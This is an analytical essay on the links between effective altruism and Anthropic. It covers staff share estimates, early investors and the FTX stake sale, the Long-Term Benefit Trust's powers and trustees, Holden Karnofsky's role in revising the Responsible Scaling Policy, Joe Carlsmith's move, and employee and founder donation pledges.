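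The number of effective altruists at Anthropic could have grown even as their share of the staff fell. For example, if 20 of the 40 people in Vendrov's office were effective altruists, and 250 of 5,000 employees are today, their number would have risen more than twelvefold while their share fell from 50% to 5%. The 20 and the 250 are hypothetical; nobody has measured either, and the true figures could be very different.

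The share falls whenever effective altruists make up a smaller part of new hires than of existing staff. If all of the original 40 stayed, Anthropic has added 4,960 people, of whom 230, or just under 5%, were effective altruists. To keep the share at half, it would have had to hire 2,480 of them. The headcount is also uncertain, and the same 250 people would be 10% of a staff of 2,500 but about 7% of a staff of 3,500.

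People can therefore describe Anthropic in opposite ways and both be right. A longtime employee who says the company has far fewer effective altruists than it used to is probably thinking of their share of the staff, and in the example the people sitting nearby are unlikely to include one. A charity looking for donors or contacts at Anthropic cares about the number of effective altruists, which has never been higher.

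Neither figure measures influence, because people who joined early tend to hold more senior posts. Zarkesh writes that few people leave the company, so many of the first employees are probably still there. If all 20 of the original effective altruists in the example stayed and are now among the 100 most senior people, they alone would make up 20% of that group, four times the share of effective altruists in the whole staff.

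An anonymous survey could replace these invented figures with real ones. It would need separate questions about whether employees call themselves effective altruists, whether they share the movement's ideas and what ties they have to it. If it covered only the label, the result might fall just because the label had become unpopular. It would miss an employee who stopped using the label after FTX collapsed but still gives a tenth of their salary to charities GiveWell recommends and works on AI because of its dangers.

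Askell helped to write Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants the model to have, and Carlsmith joined to work on the same subject. Two people barely affect the share in a company of thousands, but these two help to shape how Claude behaves with all its users. Orlowski concludes that the constitution embeds the principles of effective altruism and that it is tempting to see Anthropic as a vehicle for the movement that happens to make AI models. He argues mostly from biography, and even mentions Daniela Amodei's old job at Stripe because the payments company supports research into progress, which he regards as a disguised form of effective altruism. The words he quotes from the constitution include "virtue" and "ethical maturity", which belong to a tradition that judges people by their character and fit poorly with his picture of a philosophy that cares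 only about adding up consequences.

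## Investors, directors and trustees from effective-altruist circles

Anthropic's first backers included three of the largest donors in effective altruism's history: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. People from the movement's organisations also sat on Anthropic's board and on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors.

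### The first investors

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn, among others, for money for his new company in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article on how the investment made Tallinn a billionaire. Tallinn had already funded AI safety work for years. That May, Anthropic announced its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz also invested, but the company did not publish how much each of them put in.

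Amodei had a practical reason to approach investors like Tallinn and Moskovitz, who already took the dangers of AI seriously. He wanted to build a technology that he considered dangerous and might later want to hold back, which most investors would probably have found strange.

Bankman-Fried invested through FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and its sister firm Alameda. They paid $500 million in 2021, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. Anthropic announced in April 2022 that the round totaled $580 million, so about 86% of it came from the two firms.

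Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) puts Anthropic's valuation at the time of FTX's investment at $3.4 billion. On that figure, FTX bought between 13% and 15% of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. By early 2024 FTX owned only about 8%, presumably because Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors. An analysis that Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduced assumes that FTX originally bought 8% and so arrives at a valuation of $6.3 billion, which is probably too high.

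### The sale of the FTX stake

FTX collapsed in November 2022 in a fraud that also damaged effective altruism's reputation, and FTX's Anthropic shares passed to its bankruptcy estate. A judge approved their sale in February 2024. The $884 million that Mathews and Goldman give as the stake's price came from only the first of two sales. BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million* reports that the estate sold about two-thirds of its holding for that sum. The largest buyer was a group aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates. The trading firm Jane Street, funds managed by Fidelity and the Ford Foundation also bought shares.

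A little over two months later, the estate sold its last 15 million shares at $30 each, for just over $452 million. The whole stake brought in about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the money went towards repaying FTX's creditors. None of the known buyers in either sale was an effective altruist organisation, so what was probably the movement's largest single holding in Anthropic left its circles in 2024. The stake would be worth far more today, even though later funding rounds would have diluted the 8% further, because 1% of Anthropic was worth $17.5 billion at the market value the company reached on its first day of trading.

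### Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report from the day of the listing, quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman said they did this to avoid profiting from selling the stock. The shares would now be worth billions of dollars.

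The spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, is an obvious candidate, but whether it holds any Anthropic stock is not public. If it has the shares, the proceeds will probably fund the same kinds of grants as the rest of its money, including grants to AI safety groups that may want to criticise Anthropic. If another organisation has them, the couple may not control how it spends the money.

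Moskovitz has also become publicly uneasy about the company. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the Times, and he called on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down. An investment is therefore poor evidence that the investor approves of what the company does later.

### Open Philanthropy on the board

According to the same report, Moskovitz was for a time a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had a vote on the board. He also had close ties to the rationalists, having earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

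Anthropic seems never to have announced Muehlhauser's appointment to its board, but he was a director by 2023 and stepped down in May 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy official therefore helped oversee Anthropic for at least part of its early life, much as Karnofsky had done at OpenAI under the terms of the 2017 grant. There appears to be no public information about whether Muehlhauser's seat was connected to Moskovitz's investment.

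Anthropic announced his departure together with the arrival of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent. Kreps was the first director the Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed.

### What the Trust can do

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. At Anthropic, the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board had five seats in 2023. The Trust was to control one seat at first and a majority of three within four years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

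The investment documents for the round that Tallinn led in 2021 already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Anthropic defends the arrangement with a standard economic argument. AI may do great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over that harm, and directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to take it into account. Many effective altruists would agree, as would many economists with no ties to the movement.

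The Trust has no say over particular decisions. If the chief executive wanted to release a model before testing for catastrophic risks was finished, the trustees could not forbid the release. They could replace the directors they had elected, and the new directors, if they formed a majority, could stop the release or replace the chief executive. This would take time and a willingness to start a public fight. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

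A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it wanted this option because the structure was experimental, and that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats. A LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the Trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and that its legal agreement could easily leave it too weak to do so, even if nobody had intended that. The post also cited OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, as a warning that formal powers may not be usable in practice.

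### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new members in consultation with the company. Eight people have served so far.

| Trustee | Post when appointed | Time on the Trust | Link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | From 2023; gone by July 2026 | Very strong: he runs the Centre for Effective Altruism |
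| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Strong: former managing director of GiveWell and a speaker at EA Global |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to 2024 | Strong: former adviser to Open Philanthropy and housemate of Karnofsky |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | Moderate: worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research |
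| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | From 2023; gone by July 2026 | Weak: GiveWell has long funded her charity |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 | No known post in the movement |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Since January 2026 | No known post in the movement |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution | Since July 2026 | No known post in the movement |

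Few people have held a more official position in effective altruism than Robinson. Effective Ventures was the legal home of several of the movement's main organisations, and he went on to lead the one that runs its conferences and supports its local groups.

Shah and Christiano both have strong ties to effective altruism. Shah helped run GiveWell, though his career has mostly been in global health and he now heads a charity with no particular connection to the movement. Christiano was as close to Anthropic's founders as to effective altruism, and a critic of the Trust's independence might reasonably worry more about his friendship with Dario Amodei than about his beliefs.

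Bahl often appears in lists of Anthropic's links to effective altruism, but hers is the most doubtful entry. Her organisation, Evidence Action, runs health programmes in poor countries, such as deworming and water treatment, and GiveWell has supported it for many years. But GiveWell does not ask the charities it funds to accept its philosophy. VillageReach did not become an effective altruist organisation by accepting $10,000 from Dario Amodei in 2010. Open Philanthropy has also funded the Center for a New American Security, but hardly anyone would call Fontaine, a foreign policy expert who has worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, an effective altruist for that reason.

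GiveWell funding doesn't make a charity's leader an effective altruist, but it is still relevant. Someone who has led a GiveWell-backed charity for years will know people in the movement, understand how they reason about evidence and cost, and have a reason to stay on good terms with them. This tie is real but weak, and it doesn't help much in predicting what she would do if Anthropic wanted to release a dangerous model.

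Three or four of the first five trustees had substantial links to effective altruism, depending on whether Matheny is counted. Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By July 2026 Shah was the only one of the original five who remained. When former Federal Reserve chair Bernanke joined, Quartz (2026) listed him as the fourth member, alongside Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar.

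Because trustees choose their own successors, people with links to the movement took part in this change. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees left when Fontaine joined. Anthropic explained his appointment by pointing to the growing importance of AI for national security, and presented Cuéllar as someone who could help as governments adopted the technology. The trustees have chosen directors in a similar way. Besides Kreps, they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whose experience of a heavily regulated industry Anthropic emphasised. These would have been odd choices if the early trustees had wanted to put effective altruists in control of the company. They may have thought that experienced outsiders would oversee it better, or that a Trust full of effective altruists would look bad.

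### Amazon, Google and the founders' votes

The early investors supplied a tiny part of the money Anthropic has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a rationalist blogger's close reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts the total before the listing at $141 billion. The two rounds that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led brought in $704 million, or 0.5% of that. But early investors got much larger stakes for their money. FTX's $500 million bought at least 13% of Anthropic. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, the same amount would have bought about 0.05%.

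Large institutions led the later rounds. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it had jointly led one of them with Capital Group, Coatue and several other investment firms. The biggest outside shareholders are technology companies. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

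These two stakes come with almost no votes because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, one of several classes described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class N has the same economic rights as ordinary stock but generally no vote in elections. The two companies' influence comes instead from their business with Anthropic. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors, customers, distributors and competitors of the company.

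The seven founders control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. The founders can therefore outvote all other holders of ordinary shares combined, including Tallinn and the non-profit with Moskovitz's stake.

The Trust still has the most authority on paper, because the directors it elects now make up a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them have left, after which control will pass to the Trust. In his view, the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That description fits the recent appointees better than the original five trustees. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises, but deciding whether a new model is safe to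 release calls for knowledge closer to Christiano's.

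## Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic in 2025

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, eight months after Luke Muehlhauser, a much less well-known figure who was also from Open Philanthropy, left the company's board. Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband and Dario Amodei's former housemate, had spent more than a decade helping effective altruism's largest donors decide what to do with their money.

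### From grantmaking to safety standards

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy gradually. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he wrote that he, Moskovitz, Tuna and Alexander Berger had been discussing since 2018 how the organisation could run without him. Berger became co-chief executive in 2021, and in March 2023 Karnofsky took leave to try working directly on AI safety. He thought AI capable of transforming society might arrive within the decade. He did not consider this more likely than not, but he found the chance uncomfortably high. He also preferred building organisations to running one indefinitely, and had already handed GiveWell over to Elie Hassenfeld.

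Karnofsky began with safety standards, under which AI companies would promise not to build or release systems that tests showed to be too dangerous. Some companies were interested in regulating themselves this way, and he wanted to help the Alignment Research Center, founded by his former housemate Paul Christiano, write standards they would accept. Moskovitz said he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved" by the change, because very few people knew as much about the problem as Karnofsky did.

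Berger soon became sole chief executive. In April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking but people could easily think he still did. He wanted to remove that ambiguity, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

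Karnofsky liked Carnegie partly because it was well outside his usual network. He praised its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for taking the biggest risks from AI seriously. Cuéllar later became an Anthropic trustee. No public evidence suggests that Karnofsky had a part in that appointment, but their time at Carnegie links Cuéllar to a leading effective altruist in a way that a list of posts in the movement would not show.

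Karnofsky stayed at Carnegie only briefly. By his own account, he began spending much of his time advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would be autumn 2024. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

### An unannounced hire

Anthropic hired Karnofsky without announcing it. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman reported the move in Fortune on 13 February 2025. A spokesperson confirmed that he was a "member of the technical staff", a title that AI companies give to researchers and engineers of very different seniority. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy and other planning for highly advanced AI.

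Anthropic's silence about hiring Karnofsky is weak evidence that it wanted to hide anything, because companies rarely announce ordinary hires, though Karnofsky was hardly an ordinary one. In *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Open Philanthropy credited him with increasing its grants from a few million dollars a year to many hundreds of millions and leading it to put much more weight on global catastrophes. Many people in AI safety owed their jobs to money he had helped to direct.

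Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, had a small part in the origins of Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder. In a comment on Karnofsky's farewell post, Moskovitz thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco about fourteen years earlier, for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Conflicts of interest

With Karnofsky's arrival, three close relatives held influential roles at Anthropic. He reported to Kaplan, so he did not answer directly to his wife, Daniela Amodei, or her brother, Dario. This separation is limited, since Kaplan founded the company with both of them. Revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy also need the board's approval, and Anthropic's stock-market filing lists Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei as the chair. In the remarks Fortune printed, the spokesperson did not mention any decisions from which Karnofsky would recuse himself.

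Karnofsky had publicly discussed his conflict of interest nine months before he joined Anthropic. A reader of his Carnegie announcement suggested that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he would sell the Anthropic equity. Karnofsky replied that the shares were his wife's and that she had no current plan to sell all of them. He said they carried important voting rights, so selling them could affect how the company was run. He added that a sale would not make him impartial, because he would still be married to Anthropic's president. He called the conflict significant, said it "isn't going away", and left people to decide how much to discount his arguments.

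He also noted, as reassurance, that he had publicly said he would pause AI development worldwide if the choice were his. He believed that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, put Daniela Amodei's stake at about 241 million shares, worth $14.2 billion at the price of the last private funding round. That count includes roughly 264,500 options and stock units belonging to her husband, Karnofsky. At the same price, they would be worth at most $15.6 million, because he must pay to exercise the options. The filing may leave out awards he will receive later, but his employee equity is a very small fraction of her founder's stake, so nearly all of his financial interest in Anthropic existed before he worked there.

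The move gave Karnofsky more power to act on his views. At Carnegie he could only publish arguments, which readers were free to discount. At Anthropic he helped to write the rules for when the company must hold back its own models, and outsiders can't discount those decisions in the same way. On the other hand, people don't generally expect employees to be impartial about their employer. His earlier conflict of interest was more unusual, because he helped to decide which AI safety groups got grants while he was married to Anthropic's president. He had mostly ended that conflict by leaving Open Philanthropy, though a seat on its board would still give him a voice in an organisation that funds some of Anthropic's critics.

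### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Karnofsky had influenced Anthropic's safety rules before he advised the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled developing the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its own that September. The policy required the company to have certain protections if a model could do something dangerous, and many readers understood it to mean that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing such models until those protections were in place.

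Under the policy, Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky advised teams across the company on what these protections required. These teams had to build filters into the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy, but he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

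Karnofsky had started pushing for a fundamental change by February 2025, within weeks of joining. He objected mainly to the next level of safeguards, which people generally took to include protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the abilities that would require these safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

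Karnofsky thought it would be a mistake for a company to pause on its own. He argued that at least some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity and that it probably wouldn't persuade governments to act. Failing to show that a model is safe is very different from showing that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic turned on its protections against weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. A company that paused because of evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

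The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If it concluded that a model had crossed the line, it might have to stop, so it was under enormous pressure to conclude otherwise. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Karnofsky led the work. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also committed Anthropic to publishing reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky did not rule out that a pause might one day be right, but he didn't want the company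 to promise one in advance.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of the post called this a broken promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent. Another reader disagreed about Karnofsky and quoted his earlier report on "if-then commitments", in which he wrote that companies would delay development if the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that in the same report he had suggested an escape clause in case less careful competitors came close to building more capable models.

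The escape clause supports his reply, but his Carnegie announcement supports the critics. In it, he described his work as designing a framework in which developers commit in advance to having protections ready, or to pausing until they are, and he did not mention an exception for competitors. People who read only that post could reasonably have thought he favoured the kind of promise he later helped to remove. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments. He therefore did not break his own word as an employee, but he had helped to invent the kind of policy that contained those commitments.

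One commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the revision without mentioning the money that Karnofsky's family stood to make. The complaint has some force, because a company that may keep selling its models is probably worth more than one that has promised to stop. This proposal therefore looks like an exception to his 2024 claim that his proposals would tend to lower the equity's value. Karnofsky could answer that no leading company would have kept such a promise, so dropping it changed little. He had also worked on escape clauses in 2023, long before Anthropic paid him. But his wife already owned her shares by then, so it is unclear from the dates whether the money affected his judgement.

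Karnofsky did not make Anthropic's commitment to pause stricter, even though a leading effective altruist might have been expected to. The company would probably have changed the policy at some point without him, because its leaders expected to reach the thresholds soon and a pause would have hurt the company severely. His account of a long, laborious process that he wishes had gone faster suggests that his persistence affected when the policy changed and what replaced it. He could also defend the change in detail to sceptical readers, at least one of whom had more trust in him than in his colleagues.

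The policy has become easier to revise, as he hoped. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three new versions in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four in the five months after it. These counts don't show how much each version changed, and Karnofsky's role in the later versions is not public.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

Joe Carlsmith followed Karnofsky to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Two members of his research team there left for non-profits the same year, Tom Davidson for Forethought and Lukas Finnveden for Redwood Research.

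Carlsmith thought that helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do, but he was not sure. He took seriously the objection that the quality of an AI system's instructions hardly matters, because the most dangerous systems will ignore them. He answered that an obedient model could also do great harm if its instructions were subtly wrong, and that many real cases would fall between obedience and open defiance. He also expected the instructions to matter in ways nobody had yet foreseen.

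He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence with today's knowledge. But other companies would continue if Anthropic closed, and he felt worse when he imagined the field without it. He therefore judged that the company probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Like Karnofsky, he believed that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

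One reader wrote that the essay amounted to a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The second reader seems right, because Carlsmith answers the main objections. But his answers depend on how much safety work he and his colleagues can do inside a company under commercial pressure, and he was wary of hopes that Anthropic would act well if doing so would cripple its business.

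Carlsmith had tried to protect his independence. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares lose their value. A LessWrong reader of his essay asked why he accepted equity at all, since someone who evaluates Claude's character should not lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe to train or release the model further. Carlsmith had already conceded that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

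Carlsmith's essay is also evidence about how far Anthropic and effective altruism share ideas. He believed that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or employee of Anthropic, and that he might favour stronger regulation. He wrote this before starting work there, so he was judging partly from outside, though he knew many people at the company. If he was right, a researcher who formed his views on AI at effective altruism's largest funder held views that differed from the company's usual position.

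Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He accepted that his own move would make this slightly worse. Karnofsky had a related problem when he worked on outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The company wanted reviewers without equity or any other connection that could look like a conflict of interest. Karnofsky wrote that they were hard to find because many Anthropic employees had friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits qualified to do the job.

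## Employee donations and the founders' pledges

Most of the marriages, jobs and student pledges that link Anthropic to effective altruism date from years ago. Donations are better evidence of what its staff value now, because giving away stock is costly and the giver has to choose a cause. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported four days after the listing that about half of the staff take part in the company's donation programme. The sums are very large, but most of the money has not yet been transferred, and there seems to be no public breakdown of who will get it.

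### How the donation match works

When employees donate Anthropic stock to charity, the company adds stock of its own. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* in October 2026 that the terms depend on when a person was hired. For people who joined in 2024 or earlier, Anthropic adds three shares for each share they give, on up to half of their stock. For people who joined later, it adds one share for each, on up to a quarter. According to Canelakes, the plan documents filed with Anthropic's stock-market registration give the same ratios for longer-serving and newer staff.

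Suppose an early employee and a later hire each have $1 million in stock and give as much as Anthropic will match. The early employee gives $500,000 and the company adds $1.5 million, so charity receives $2 million. The later hire gives $250,000 and the company adds $250,000, so charity receives $500,000. Charity therefore receives four dollars for each dollar the early employee gives and two for each dollar the later hire gives.

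Anthropic was already advertising the 3-for-1 match to job applicants in 2022. Because the match was very valuable to applicants who intended to give away half of their stock but worth nothing to those who meant to keep it all, it has probably attracted generous people to the company as well as encouraging existing employees to give.

Many donors put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity that holds the money until the donor recommends where to send it. Donors usually get the tax deduction when the shares enter the account, and no law requires the account to pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy, whose chief executive told AP that people working in AI "are giving now".

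The company pays its match in Class N stock, the non-voting class that Amazon and Google also hold. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, these shares usually convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that receives matched stock can therefore sell it for the full price, but it gets no say in who runs Anthropic.

Weinberg reported that the programme cost Anthropic more than $660 million between October 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic paid in stock rather than cash, so its shareholders bore the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. If the whole expense was matching stock, valued at the same price as the employees' gifts, then employees gave between $220 million (if every gift earned the 3-for-1 match) and $660 million (if every gift earned the 1-for-1 match) in those six months, before they could sell their shares on a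 stock exchange.

Much more money is on its way. Canelakes cites an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. That is an average match of $2.30 for each dollar given, which implies that about 65% of the pledged stock earns the 3-for-1 match and the rest 1-for-1. Pledges from people who joined by the end of 2024, together with their matches, would then account for about $60 billion of the $76 billion total, or nearly four-fifths.

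That calculation depends on the accuracy of TechCrunch's estimate, but the general conclusion is hard to avoid. Early employees received their stock when it was cheap, can give a larger fraction of it and get a better match. Effective altruists were more common among the early staff than they probably are today, so they probably account for a much larger share of the donations than of the workforce.

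### The founders' promise

The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth in the company. AP valued this promise at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Lichtenberg reported that the founders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. Eighty per cent of that is 1.34 billion shares, which is consistent with AP's figure. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.3 billion to the value of the promise.

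Less than a month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the seven founders' stakes at about $99 billion, based on the price of the last private funding round. The rise in the share price over those few weeks made their pledge about 40% more valuable.

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. In its filing, Anthropic described them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Many people have kept the Giving What We Can pledge for years, although it isn't legally enforceable either, but very few of them had as much as $16 billion at stake.

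Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AP that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". There is some reason to expect better of Dario Amodei, who gave away $10,000 as a graduate student and promised a tenth of his income at about the same time. Much less is publicly known about giving by most of the other founders. Even if all seven keep their pledges, each would still have about $4 billion at the listing price, so the sacrifice, though real, would hardly affect how they live.

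### The company's own fund

Journalists often add Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund to the donations of the staff and the founders. Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and committed 5% of its shares to it. The fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, in which case the first addition could come at $124.50 a share.

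Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company rather than an independent charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this form makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, and rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It mentions large gifts to traditional non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which has not been one of effective altruism's main causes. Anthropic has given no timetable for payouts, so for now it still controls the shares.

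The following table compares the three sources. The figure for employees scales TechCrunch's estimate to the listing price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | Each founder | By November 2027 at the latest, with some perhaps in May |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable announced |
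| Employees' pledges and the match | $66 billion | Mainly the employees | For most shares, by mid-May 2027 |

TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion covers the fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $95 a share, but not the founders' promise. With the promise included, the total at the listing price is about $248 billion. That equals 40% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025, though Anthropic's money will probably arrive over decades, if it all arrives. In May 2026, before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of Stripe roughly estimated that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, or 6% of what Americans gave in 2025.

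### Where the money is likely to go

A lock-up, a standard agreement not to sell shares for a period after a listing, lasts up to 180 days for most holders, though it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year. AP reported that many employees cannot even give away most of their stock until the spring, so the largest donations will have to wait.

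The staff have said little in public about their plans. Jasmine Sun heard many of them discuss how to allocate their charitable stock, but she did not report what they decided. Most predictions come from charities that hope to receive the money. Woo expects some of it to go to causes that traditional donors overlook, such as wild animals, because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a non-profit that funds research on wild animal welfare. He told AP that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

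Some of these organisations have acted on their income forecasts, which makes the forecasts more credible. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more money for such work in the future. These preparations suggest that both organisations expect employees to give some of their money to causes other than AI safety.

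The gifts that are already public look quite different. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children. Anthropic itself has pledged $50 million to a fund for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme run by firefighters and GLIDE, a local charity. The company has also promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits to help those organisations use AI. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending rather than charity.

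None of the charitable gifts is a typical effective altruist donation. GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs about $5,500, so the $500,000 that went to San Francisco charities could have saved about 90 children from malaria. But companies have ordinary reasons to give where their offices are, and Anthropic's choices are poor evidence of what its employees will do with their own stock.

### Generosity without effective altruism

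The promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth shows that they think they should not keep most of it, but not that they would fund bednets over a concert hall, or that they compare charities at all. Rich people give for many reasons, including religion, gratitude, guilt and the wish to be remembered. Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his fortune, largely to libraries, universities and foundations, a century before the term "effective altruism" existed.

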